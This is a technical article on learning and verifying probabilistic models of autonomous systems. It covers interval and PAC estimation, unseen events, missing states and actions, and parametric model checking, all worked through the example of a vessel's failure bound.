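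The 0.710 guarantee covers new weather only if it comes from the same distribution as the sampled weather. It no longer applies if the drone moves to a stormier coast, no matter how many flights were used to compute it.

### Ranges that move with the data

Hoeffding's ranges are often too wide to be useful early on. With 6 failures in 40 visits, the range for p runs from 0 to 0.36, and the worst-case failure probability is 0.15. In their 2022 paper, Suilen and colleagues propose linearly updating intervals, which the runtime monitor of Skurka and colleagues also uses. The engineers choose a prior range for each transition and a prior strength, which is itself a range and states how many observations the prior is worth. After k occurrences in N visits, the new range is

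```
new lower end = (n · old lower end + k) / (n + N)
new upper end = (n · old upper end + k) / (n + N)
```

Both ends are weighted averages, like the Bayesian estimate with a Dirichlet prior, but the prior strength n depends on whether the observed frequencies fit the old ranges. If they fit, the method uses the higher strength. If they don't, prior and data are in conflict, and the method switches to the lower strength so that the data count for more. Any frequency above its range triggers the switch for all the upper ends in the row, and any frequency below its range triggers it for all the lower ends.

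Take a prior range for p of 0.02 to 0.08, with a strength of 50 to 100 visits, followed by 6 failures in 40. The observed 15% is above 0.08. The 85% of safe passages is also below its prior range of 0.92 to 0.98, so both ends use n = 50:

```
(50 · 0.02 + 6) / 90 = 0.078
(50 · 0.08 + 6) / 90 = 0.111
```

The failure probability now lies between 0.037 and 0.053, and the manager would report a violation at every value in the range. Without the switch, the range for p would have been 0.057 to 0.100, which still includes values that meet the requirement. After the update, the method adds the 40 visits to both strengths, raising them to 90 and 140.

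In six simulated environments, including a slippery grid and a simplified aircraft encounter, the method was the first to find an optimal policy. Policies based on single estimates often performed worse than their models had predicted, while policies based on ranges usually, but not always, performed at least as well as predicted.

### When the probabilities change

As the strengths grow, the ranges respond more slowly. In the earlier example of the vessel whose p jumps from 0.05 to 0.15 after 1,000 visits, the range is 0.056 to 0.061 after another 100 visits, with 65 failures in total. Every value in this range meets the requirement, although the vessel no longer does.

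Suilen and colleagues solve this by capping the strengths. If the vessel's strengths are capped at 50 and 100, the same 100 visits move the range to 0.116–0.118, and the violation is obvious. However, the ranges then no longer converge to the true values.

They tested the cap on a chain of 30 states. One action moves to the next state with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, a second reverses these probabilities, and a third makes both outcomes equally likely. The goal is to reach the last state in as few steps as possible. They swapped the probabilities of the first two actions after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 simulated runs. A system that kept its old policy would then practically never reach the last state.

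Linearly updating intervals were the only method tested that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made them adapt faster. The other methods, which were single estimates and the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2, had similar caps. The system also had to try other actions at random 20% of the time, because otherwise it might never have detected that they had improved. The swap is an extreme change, and a rise in p from 0.05 to 0.15 is much harder to detect.

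Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding's ranges out of this test because the guarantee on those ranges becomes meaningless when the probability changes. On the vessel, 65 failures in 1,100 visits give a 95% range of 0.018 to 0.100, which excludes the new value of 0.15.

The capped range on the vessel has a different weakness. Each update shrinks its width by a fixed fraction, and a conflict between prior and data can widen it again only in rows with more than two outcomes. After a few hundred visits, the range is practically a single number that follows recent data, much like an estimate with observation ageing.

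### Events that have never happened

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses continuous-time Markov chains, in which each transition has a rate per unit of time instead of a probability per step. It applies one estimator to events that happen regularly and another to events that have not happened.

The estimator for regular events resembles linearly updating intervals. Engineers give a range for the prior rate and a range for the prior's strength, expressed as a length of time. The estimator checks each end of the rate range separately for conflict with the data. When the data lie above the prior range, the upper end uses the weaker prior and moves quickly, while the lower end keeps the stronger prior and moves slowly. For the vessel's 6 failures in 40 visits, this gives a range of 0.057 to 0.111 instead of 0.078 to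 0.111. The range is wider because the prior and the data disagree, which seems the more sensible response.

Catastrophic failures need a different approach because the estimated rate of an event that has never occurred depends almost entirely on the prior, and experts can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for such an event. Zhao and colleagues instead ask experts only how likely the rate is to fall into each of a few ranges. Infinitely many priors fit these probabilities, so the estimator returns the lowest and highest average rates that any of them would give after t hours without the event.

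Suppose experts are 90% sure that a vessel's steering fails less than once in 1,000 hours, and certain that it fails less than once in 100 hours.

| Hours without a failure | Lowest estimate per hour | Highest estimate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 500 | 0.000007 | 0.00108 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.00101 |

The highest estimate never drops below 0.001 failures per hour, however long the steering works, because one of the priors that fit the experts' answer puts the entire 90% at exactly that rate. Failure-free operation can only rule out the remaining 10%. If the required rate is lower, the experts have to commit to a lower band in advance.

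### Inspecting mooring chains under water

The test case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clear the growth with a water jet. An attempt can succeed, fail, or damage the chain or the vehicle so badly that the mission ends. After a failed attempt, the vehicle either tries again or skips the chain, leaving it for another mission.

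The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible, but the probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed what remains in the battery. Before each attempt, it updates its ranges, lists the plans for the remaining chains and checks each plan against both limits.

At chain 3, eight plans included cleaning it, and they differed in which later chains to clean.

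| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans within the limits | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 8 | the plan that cleans the most chains | failed |
| Second | 7 | one of three plans tied for the most chains | failed |
| Third | 5 | the only one of those three still within the limits | succeeded |

Each failure used energy and raised the estimated failure rate. The prior for that rate was about 0.016 to 0.018 per time unit and carried only as much weight as 10 to 20 time units of observation, so a single failure had a large effect. For example, a failure after five time units moves the range to between 0.053 and 0.079. When the vehicle reached the last chain, it had cleaned three chains, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

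The estimated damage rate depends heavily on a small part of the prior. The simulation used a prior that assigned 88% probability to rates below about 10⁻⁸, 10% to rates from there up to about 10⁻⁷, and 2% to higher rates, with no upper limit. As a result, the highest estimate after 100 time units without damage is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, several hundred times the top of the middle range. Engineers who set such a prior should focus mostly on the last 2%.

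### Ranges that only reflect the prior

Hoeffding's range contains the true probability with a stated confidence. The ranges of Suilen and of Zhao have no such guarantee and instead show how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. With enough data, almost any prior leads to the same estimate, but that estimate can still be wrong because the data contain chance variation.

The influence of the prior falls in proportion to 1/N, but the sampling error falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so the range eventually becomes narrower than the error in its position. In the table, the true p is 0.05, the prior is 0.02 to 0.08 with strength 50 to 100, and the manager processes all the visits in one batch. The widths are for an observed frequency of exactly 5%.

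| Visits to N | Width of linearly updating range | Chance that it contains 0.05 | Width of Hoeffding's range (at least 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.043 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 39% | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 13% | 0.027 |

The separate checks that Zhao and colleagues use raise the 73% to about 99%, but make no difference at 1,000 visits or more. They call their estimator for unseen events robust, meaning that the true rate lies within the range. Their theorem proves only that every prior consistent with the experts' answers gives an estimate within the range.

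Meggendorfer and colleagues state that linearly updating intervals cannot provide PAC guarantees. These intervals can still be useful. After 10,000 visits, the interval typically misses the true p by about 0.002, which is harmless when the margin is 0.012. Suilen and colleagues also started with intervals from almost 0 to almost 1. Such wide intervals take longer to become too narrow, which may explain why their predictions were mostly safe.

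Schnitzer and colleagues allow linearly updating intervals when deriving a policy, where a poor range only reduces performance, but require PAC ranges when certifying it. A vessel's manager could likewise choose its manoeuvres with the fast linearly updating intervals and base any claim about the bound of 0.03 on the slow PAC ranges.

### Narrowing ranges through shared causes

The methods described so far learn each transition separately, although many transitions have a common cause. If two transitions are known to have the same probability, engineers can pool their counts, which is called parameter tying. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends this to any known formula that links the transitions.

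Suppose the vessel's risk p near traffic depends on an unknown radar error θ. By day p = 0.02 + 0.3·θ, and at dusk p = 0.02 + 0.6·θ. The records give p a range of 0.04 to 0.08 by day and 0.05 to 0.10 at dusk.

- The daytime range allows values of θ from 0.067 to 0.2.
- The dusk range allows values from 0.05 to 0.133.
- Only values from 0.067 to 0.133 fit both, so p lies between 0.04 and 0.06 by day and between 0.06 and 0.10 at dusk.

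Without any new daytime observations, the worst-case failure probability of a daytime voyage drops from 0.038 to 0.029, which meets the bound. The confidence stays the same because the true θ lies in both ranges whenever both are correct.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared this with separate ranges in simulated benchmarks, using the same 100,000 runs and 99.9% confidence for both. The separate ranges already used parameter tying.

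| Benchmark | Quantity | Separate ranges | Ranges linked by formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5,463 states | success probability | 0.670–0.814 | 0.719–0.767 |
| Mars rover, 191,868 states | success probability | 0–0.797 | 0.488–0.515 |
| Betting game, 13,500 states | expected winnings | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 |

The rover sends messages over unreliable channels, and its chance of getting one through depends on its position and each channel's reliability. When the ranges were treated separately, the worst case was certain failure. Linking the ranges made the result about 30 times narrower and increased the computing time only from 92 to 115 seconds.

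These results still lose some precision. Ideally, the worst case would use one value of θ throughout the model, but finding a robust policy under that condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The researchers therefore use the formulas to narrow each range and then solve an ordinary interval MDP, in which the worst case may use a different θ in each state. This can only make the bound more cautious. A tighter version gave 0.725 to 0.761 for the aircraft, but took 47 seconds instead of 6 and didn't finish within two hours for the rover. Even the faster version ran out of time on a betting game with more than 185,000 different formulas.

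The models above treat the behaviour of other ships as chance, but those ships make decisions. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PAC learning to two players who act at the same time, which would suit two ships steering around each other. However, a single learner has to control both players while collecting data, and a vessel cannot control the other ship.

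Linking the ranges can also reveal that a formula is wrong. If the records had put p at dusk between 0.03 and 0.05, θ could be at most 0.05 at dusk but would have to be at least 0.067 by day, so no value would fit both. When the ranges are computed at 99.9% confidence, correct formulas lead to such a contradiction with a probability of at most 0.1%. After a contradiction, the manager can fall back on the separate ranges, which don't depend on the formulas, and tell the engineers that something in their account of the radar is wrong. The separate ranges alone would not have revealed the error, because each looks plausible by itself.

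## Adding states, transitions and actions the model lacked

A contradiction between probability ranges can show engineers that part of their model is wrong, but narrowing the ranges cannot add a missing transition. Suilen and colleagues formally assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible and has to learn only how likely they are. If a half-submerged container lets the vessel go straight from clear water to a loss of safe distance, and the model lacks that transition, the learning rules leave its probability at 0 because they update only the transitions already in the model.

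### How much the learner knows in advance

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) sort learning problems by what information about the transitions is available before the learner collects data.

| Setting | Known in advance | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Every transition and its probability | The whole table, including p = 0.05 |
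| Grey box | Which transitions are possible | From clear water, the vessel can only stay there, meet traffic or arrive |
| Black box | A lower bound, p_min, on every probability above zero | Anything that can happen in a step does so at least, say, once in 1,000 steps |
| No knowledge | Neither | Only the log |

The interval methods described so far belong to the grey-box setting. With no prior knowledge of the model, finite data cannot in general give a PAC guarantee about what eventually happens. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that it eventually lands heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and a long run of tails is consistent with both cases.

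A drifting object will eventually hit a vessel anchored permanently in an empty bay if the probability of a collision at each step is fixed and above zero. A million steps without a collision don't show that the probability is zero, because it could be one in a billion.

The four-state vessel is less exposed because its voyages end. It spends about 4.9 steps of each voyage in clear water, so a danger that strikes with a small probability q per step adds at most about 5q to its failure probability. Its engineers therefore only have to show that q is small, rather than prove that there is no unseen danger.

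### A fifth state for everything else

Suppose the engineers add a state F for any situation that the table lacks. The vessel enters F from clear water with probability q, which they subtract from the probability of staying in clear water. Since they know nothing about what happens in F, they count it as certain failure. With p = 0.05, the failure probability becomes

```
x_C = (0.005 + q) / (0.205 + q)
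```

This stays within 0.03 only if q is below about 0.0012, or one step in 840. The vessel can tolerate one bad encounter in sixteen near traffic, but far fewer surprises in clear water, because it spends ten times as many steps there and the model treats every surprise as a failure.

If the true probability of F at each step from clear water is q, the chance of seeing no F in n such steps is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.0012, this drops to 5% after about 2,500 steps, or just over 500 voyages. After that many steps without F, the engineers can rule out any q above 0.0012 with 95% confidence. A single vessel making one voyage a day would need 17 months to collect this data, and a fleet of 50 would need about ten days.

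Reaching the same conclusion with Hoeffding's inequality would take more than a million steps. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for probabilities close to 0 or 1. For an event that has never happened, the one-sided version of this interval gives exactly the count above.

The 2,500 steps use up the vessel's entire margin, which leaves no room for error in p. With both numbers uncertain, the requirement holds if

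```
0.1·p + q ≤ 0.0062
```

If the records show only that p is below 0.06, then q must be below about 0.0002, and ruling out a larger value takes about 16,000 steps. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

### Learning which transitions exist

A lower bound on the transition probabilities allows a stronger conclusion: that the list of transitions is complete. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use such a bound to decide when a simulated run is stuck in a part of the model that it can't leave. If an exit exists, each visit finds it with probability at least p_min. The chance of overlooking it is therefore at most δ after

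```
n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)
```

visits. With δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.0012, this again gives about 2,500.

A learner that builds its list of successors from observation needs more visits, because it has to allow for several missing successors. No state can have more than 1/p_min successors, so Ashok and colleagues divide the permitted error by that number. This raises the requirement for the vessel's clear-water row to about 8,100 steps. The engineers needed only 2,500 because they had fixed the list beforehand and put everything else into F.

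Meggendorfer, Kueffner and their colleagues describe another test, which computes a lower bound on the probability of each observed successor. The list is considered complete once these bounds sum to at least 1 − p_min, because too little probability remains for another transition. On the clear-water row, this would take about 13 million steps with Hoeffding's ranges. Counting needs far fewer steps here because the test must estimate three common probabilities to within 0.0004 each to exclude one rare event.

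Kueffner and colleagues suggest allocating, for example, half of the permitted error to finding the transitions and the rest to estimating their probabilities. If the number of states is also unknown, the learner can reserve half of its permitted error for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on. To avoid losing confidence through repeated checks, they use confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the manager checks them. On average, their tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

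Until the list of successors is complete, the worst case has to include unknown ones. Suppose 1,000 steps from clear water have matched the table exactly, and the row for near traffic is known. With a 5% error rate for each transition, the lower bounds for staying, meeting traffic and arriving add up to 0.88. In the black-box setting, the remaining probability of 0.12 could lead straight to failure, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.42. In the grey-box setting, the same data give an upper bound of 0.052, because the remaining 0.12 can at worst lead to near traffic.

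Ashok and colleagues found a similar gap on 16 benchmark problems, each with a 30-minute time limit. When their algorithm was given the number of successors for each action, it narrowed the result to within 0.01 on 15 of them. In the black-box setting, it got within 0.1 on only six, and on five it produced nothing useful. Even this was a large improvement on an earlier method, which would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update.

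A value for p_min is sometimes available. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, where scientists usually know bounds on the rates. They also cite the opposite view, that for things like error rates it is easier to list the possible transitions than to bound their probabilities. Both are difficult at sea. No physical law sets a minimum frequency for lost containers, and engineers who choose a p_min for convenience are assuming that nothing rarer can happen.

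Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, try p_min = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, instead of choosing a single value, and tighten the permitted error at each stage. At some stage the guess falls below the true minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage, but the learner can't tell when it has reached that stage. If the rarest transition on the vessel had a probability of 1 in 5,000, the guess would first be low enough at stage 13, but the data at stage 12 might show nothing wrong. The result is therefore reassuring about learning in the long run but gives no guarantee for the next voyage.

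### Estimating the probability of something new

The count for F assumes that nothing unexpected has happened yet. A real log usually contains a few oddities, and these carry information about how many more there are. In 1953 I. J. Good published an estimator, which he credited to Alan Turing, for the total probability of everything not yet observed:

```
unseen probability ≈ (number of kinds observed exactly once) / n
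```

To see why the estimate works, we can treat each observation in the log as if it were the latest. It would have been new if no other observation in the log is of its kind, so the share of such observations estimates the chance that the next one will be new. *STADS* (2018) applies this to software testing, where it estimates the chance that the next test input will show behaviour that no earlier input showed.

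Suppose the vessel's log classifies 400 encounters by type of craft, and six types appear once each. The estimate is 6/400, so about 1.5% of future encounters will involve a type not in the log. If all of these ended in a loss of safe distance, p would rise from 0.05 to 0.064 and the vessel would violate its requirement. If one in five did, p would be about 0.052 and the vessel would meet it.

The estimate is rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error for independent observations can be as high as about 0.61/n. For 400 encounters, that means a typical error of up to 0.04, well above the estimate of 0.015. When no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives 0, which is too optimistic. For example, after 2,500 steps in which the vessel only stayed in clear water, met traffic or arrived, the estimate for F is 0, but the 95% upper bound is 0.0012.

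Successive observations of a moving system also depend on each other. If the radar logs every contact once a minute and a ship stays in range for ten minutes, a type of craft that the vessel has met only once appears ten times in the log. No type then appears exactly once, so the estimate falls to 0 however many types are still missing. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) prove in *Just Wing It* that this error can persist however long the record grows when a Markov chain tends to stay in the same state.

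Their correction compares each observation only with those outside a window around it. If the window is long enough for the chain's state to become nearly independent of its earlier state, the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to T/n, where T is the number of steps this takes (the mixing time). On the vessel, it would be simpler to log each encounter once.

The share of a system's operation that falls in thinly covered states depends on how finely engineers define the states. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures this share, counting a state as thinly covered if it has fewer than some minimum number of observations. One of the paper's datasets has 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Classifying the recordings by activity alone gives 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and also adding the intensity of movement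 gives 78. Each refinement raised the share in thinly covered states.

With a still finer division, about 95% of operation fell in states with fewer than five observations. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, though this probably reflects the small sample more than anything about hospitals. The calculation weights each state by its observed frequency, so states that never occurred get zero weight and the true share tends to be higher.

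The vessel's four-state model has the opposite problem. It treats every encounter as "near traffic", so its estimate of p averages over ships that may behave quite differently. Finer states would show those differences but leave many rows with hardly any data.

These counts assume that the probabilities have stayed the same. If a shipping line starts using a new route and its vessels lose containers there, 2,500 quiet steps from the previous month provide no evidence about the new danger. If the engineers notice the change, they have to discard those steps and start counting again. Even the fleet of 50 needs ten days to rebuild the evidence, and until then its statistics don't support the bound of 0.03.

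### Actions the system doesn't know it has

A model can also lack an action. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the learner knows every available action in each state it has visited, because one missing action can completely change the best achievable result. A missing action is less serious for a safety bound than a missing state. The failure probability of the vessel's current policy doesn't depend on manoeuvres the policy never uses, so the guarantee still holds. But when the current policy violates the requirement, an undiscovered manoeuvre may be the only way to meet it.

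*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a decision maker who realises there may be actions she hasn't thought of. The model adds an "explore" action to every state. Exploring leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

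It can rise with t, as when someone searches a phone for its power button and has fewer places left to try. It can also fall, as when a mathematician looks for a proof and repeated failure suggests that there isn't one.

With one action left to find, the chance of still not having found it after T attempts is

```
(1 − D(1,1)) · (1 − D(1,2)) · … · (1 − D(1,T))  ≤  e^−(D(1,1) + … + D(1,T))
```

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the chance of missing the action falls to zero. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the chance never falls below some positive number. Halpern and colleagues prove that the decision maker can learn to act near-optimally if the sum is infinite, and that no algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite.

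The speed at which the sum grows determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T, learning takes polynomial time, meaning that the time is bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time can be exponential. Four simple choices of D(1, t) show how large the difference is:

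| Discovery probability at attempt t | Attempts for a 95% chance of discovery | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 299 | 459 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 19 | 99 |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2), roughly 1/(t·ln t) | about a million | about 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, the first attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, far more often than in the first row. But the chance of never finding the action stays above one half however long the search lasts, even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

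The favourable case is common in engineering. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter, where engineers can divide the possible control inputs into a finite number of settings. Picking settings at random then gives a constant discovery probability, so learning takes polynomial time. A vessel's manager could search combinations of speed and rudder angle in the same way. In less structured problems, the main difficulty is knowing D, which their algorithm needs as an input but which describes what the decision maker is unaware of.

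That algorithm, URMAX, is optimistic. It treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, so its policy favours unfamiliar actions. It stops exploring a state once the sum of discovery probabilities is large enough. Like other optimistic exploration, this is better suited to a simulator than to the sea, where an untested manoeuvre near traffic changes the state.

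Halpern and colleagues also consider unknown states a minor problem, because the learner can add a state when an action first leads to it. That is reasonable when the aim is to collect rewards over a long period, but less reassuring for a vessel that may collide with something the first time it enters a new state.

### Learning a missing variable from an expert

A vessel can discover a new manoeuvre through random exploration, but it can't learn this way that it should have been paying attention to fishing nets. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) uses an expert to provide such information. In a factored MDP, each state is a combination of variables, such as visibility and type of craft, and the model predicts each variable from the few others that influence it. The learner starts with only some of the variables and actions, and acquires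 the rest through three kinds of exchange with the expert.

- If the learner performs badly for long enough, the expert names an action that would have been better in the last step. The learner may never have heard of this action, in which case it adds it to the model.
- Two pieces of advice can seem to contradict each other. The learner then asks which variable had different values on the two occasions, and the expert names one.
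- The same apparent state can produce two different rewards. Since the method assumes that rewards depend only on the state, the learner asks which variable it is missing.

Suppose the expert says after one encounter that the vessel should have slowed down, and after another that it should have held its course. The vessel's table records both encounters as the same state, "near traffic". The learner asks what was different, the expert answers that one of the boats was towing a net, and the learner splits the state in two. The third kind of exchange would help less here, because safe distance is lost by chance and two identical encounters can end differently.

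The old records don't show which boats had nets, so the learner can't divide its past counts between the two new states. It discards the counts and keeps the old probabilities as a weak prior. In the experiments, the prior had a total weight of five observations. If the vessel had estimated p = 0.05 from 1,000 visits, both new states would start at 0.05 with a weight of 2.5 visits each. A single failure near a net would then raise that state's estimate to 0.32.

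A better model can therefore have a weaker guarantee than the one it replaces, although some of the lost evidence is recoverable. For example, if one encounter in ten involves a net, an overall rate of 0.05 means that the rate near nets is at most 0.5.

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard planning problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee and should take an umbrella if it rains. The learner started with one of the six variables and one of the four actions, and learned the optimal policy. The larger problem, a factory, has 774,144 combinations of state and action. The learner started with one of the 14 variables and four of the 14 actions, and again converged on optimal behaviour. On both problems, a version that reset everything it had learned after each discovery took longer.

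A more tolerant expert often never mentioned the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it. This agrees with the paper's theorem, which guarantees that the learner's shortfall eventually falls below what the expert tolerates, provided every variable matters to the optimal policy. For a vessel, a rare danger may affect average performance so little that a tolerant expert never mentions it.

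The theorem also assumes an expert who knows the true model completely and never makes a mistake. No such expert exists for a situation the vessel's designers didn't anticipate. A remote operator who can see the net on camera is a more realistic source of advice, but may be wrong about what to do and can't supply probabilities.

### What a new state contains on the first encounter

The easiest new state to fill in is a new combination of known attributes. The situation grid of Vázquez and colleagues already has a cell for every combination, whether or not any test reached it. A factored model can also supply some of the probabilities. If fog lasts into the next step with probability 0.9 and heavy traffic with probability 0.8, and neither affects the other, then both last with probability 0.72, even if the vessel has never encountered them together.

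The risk of failure is harder to derive because it may depend on both. Innes and Lascarides store each prediction as a decision tree, which can give the same probability to several combinations. If the tree does not test for fog when traffic is heavy, it assigns heavy traffic in fog the same risk as heavy traffic in clear weather. No data support that figure for fog, because heavy traffic and fog have never occurred together.

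Automata learning can find a state the model lacked in the existing records. It starts from sequences of actions and observations and works out which states could have produced them. Its best-known algorithm, L*, treats two histories as the same state until some continuation distinguishes them, then splits the state. The version for MDPs compares how often different observations follow each history.

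The traffic that bunches near harbour mouths is a suitable case. If the chance of meeting traffic is 0.1 per step before the first encounter and 0.3 afterwards, about 60 steps from each period give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The vessel collects that many in about 40 voyages.

The vessel already has data on a state found in this way, because it has passed through that state many times without distinguishing it from others. But Suilen and colleagues note that these methods give only single estimates of the probabilities and make strong assumptions about the structure of the MDP. The methods also can't find a state the vessel has never entered.

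**A repaired planning model.** From 2019, the SAIL-ON programme of the US defence research agency DARPA funded work on agents that cope with unannounced changes to their environment. One result was HYDRA, which Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. HYDRA plans with a model of how its world works and compares the events the model predicts with those it observes. If they differ too much, it searches for small changes to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that make the predictions fit the observations.

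If a vessel starts to drift, HYDRA could account for the motion in this way by assuming a stronger current in its model. The repair can be quick because one surprising run contains many measurements, but changing a constant is closer to adjusting a parameter than to adding a state. HYDRA's planning language also describes what will happen without giving probabilities, so a repaired model contains no failure probability to check against the bound of 0.03.

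Language models can propose states that no designer listed and no log contains. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins et al., 2025), a language model reads a description of a new situation, picks out what is relevant and writes a small probabilistic program about it. Ordinary probabilistic inference on that program then answers questions about the situation. On stories about sporting contests, these answers matched people's judgements better than those of a language model alone. This is evidence that the programs capture what people consider plausible, but not that their probabilities are correct.

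*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with data. A language model generates programs that describe how a partly hidden environment behaves, and the system tests each program against recorded experience and returns the mismatches for revision. In experiments that included searches by real mobile robots, this could work better than learning a table of probabilities from scratch. When a system first encounters a situation, it has no recorded experience of it to test against, so the numbers in the program are still guesses.

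Whether a guess matters can be calculated for the vessel. Suppose a language model identifies the half-submerged container, adds a state for it and estimates that an encounter ends in a loss of safe distance with probability r, and otherwise returns the vessel to clear water. The earlier formula still applies, with q·r in place of q:

```
x_C = (0.005 + q·r) / (0.205 + q·r)
```

If containers appear with probability 0.0005 per step, the vessel meets its requirement whatever r is, so the manager can ignore the guess. If they appear with probability 0.002, the vessel meets the requirement only if r is below about 0.59. The proof would then succeed with a guess of 0.3 and fail with a guess of 0.8, so the verdict would depend on a number that nobody has measured.

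Four encounters without a loss of safe distance would show with 95% confidence that r is below 0.59. At 0.002 encounters per step, the vessel would need about 400 voyages on average to meet four containers. It would also have to sail on past them, because stopping at every container would provide no data on r.

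## Verifying a changed model in time

After adding a state for floating containers, the vessel's manager has to recompute the failure probability before the next decision that depends on it. With five states this takes microseconds, but models grow quickly. The ship described by Vázquez and colleagues has 18 possible situations. Adding ten conditions with three values each would raise that to over a million, and the manager may have to check several manoeuvres on a model of that size.

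### A formula derived in advance

Parametric model checking moves most of the work to design time. The engineers replace the probabilities that may change with letters, and a tool derives a formula for the failure probability. With n for the vessel's chance of meeting traffic and a for its chance of arriving, the formula is

```
x_C = n·p / (a + n·p)
```

With the table's values for n and a, this becomes p/(2 + p). During operation, the manager only inserts its latest estimates into the formula. Filieri and colleagues named their tool WM, for "working mom", after a mother who cooks meals first and warms them up later.

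Tests on 128 random Markov chains, with 50 to 500 states and about 40 parameters each, compared evaluating WM's formulas with running the model checkers PRISM and MRMC. The model checkers slowed down quickly as the chains grew, while evaluating a formula took nearly constant time, orders of magnitude less. Deriving the formula takes longer. WM needed up to five minutes for chains with 100 states and up to 45 parameters. An older tool, PARAM, almost always needed more than five hours for 100 states and 10 parameters.

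The manager can also use the formula to choose a response. Because the vessel's overall risk depends only on the product n·p, taking a route with a tenth less traffic lowers it as much as cutting the risk of each encounter by a tenth.

An engine failure is a different matter. Suppose the engine fails with probability d per step in clear water, and a drifting vessel loses its safe distance with probability f and otherwise returns to clear water after a repair. The engineers then need a new formula:

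```
x_C = (n·p + d·f) / (a + n·p + d·f)
```

If the engine fails once in 500 steps and 70% of drifts end badly, the failure probability is 0.031, which violates the bound. The old formula doesn't include d or f, so it still gives 0.024.

Engineers who foresee engine failures can include d from the start and set it to 0 until they need it, which turns a structural change into a parameter change. Filieri and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the numbers will vary and that engineers can anticipate which ones, so the method is fastest for the changes engineers most expect. Even when they foresee a change, the formula can become undefined if a transition disappears. If a and p both fall to 0, the vessel's formula becomes 0/0, although a vessel that never fails has a failure probability of 0.

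### When the formula gets too large

For larger models, the formula can be a fraction of two enormous polynomials. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) keeps it manageable by splitting the chain into fragments, which are groups of states that the system can enter through only one state. The paper's tool derives a small formula for each fragment, replaces the fragment with a single state, and derives another formula for the reduced chain.

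An encounter with traffic could be a fragment of the vessel's model. Suppose the vessel detects the other ship late with probability l. It then loses its safe distance 32% of the time, compared with 2% after timely detection:

```
p = 0.32·l + 0.02·(1 − l)
```

With l = 0.1, this gives the earlier value of p = 0.05. If a worn radar raises l to 0.2, p rises to 0.08 and the failure probability to 0.038. Engineers could also add a state for a radar dropout during an encounter. As long as every encounter still ends in clear water or a loss of safe distance, they only need to rederive the formula for p. Adding an engine failure in clear water, however, would change the outer formula.

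Fang and colleagues tested the method on a currency-trading system with six operations, each of which can call on one or more interchangeable services. These are the times to derive a formula for the probability of success:

| Services per operation | With fragments | Storm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.9 s | 0.01 s | 0.4 s |
| Five, chosen at random | 8.2 s | 593 s | over 60 min |
| Five, tried in order with retries | 496 s | over 60 min | over 60 min |

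Across 21 variants of the system and four properties, the fragment method finished all 84 analyses within an hour, while Storm finished 31 and PRISM finished 15. Storm was usually faster for models with up to 20 parameters.

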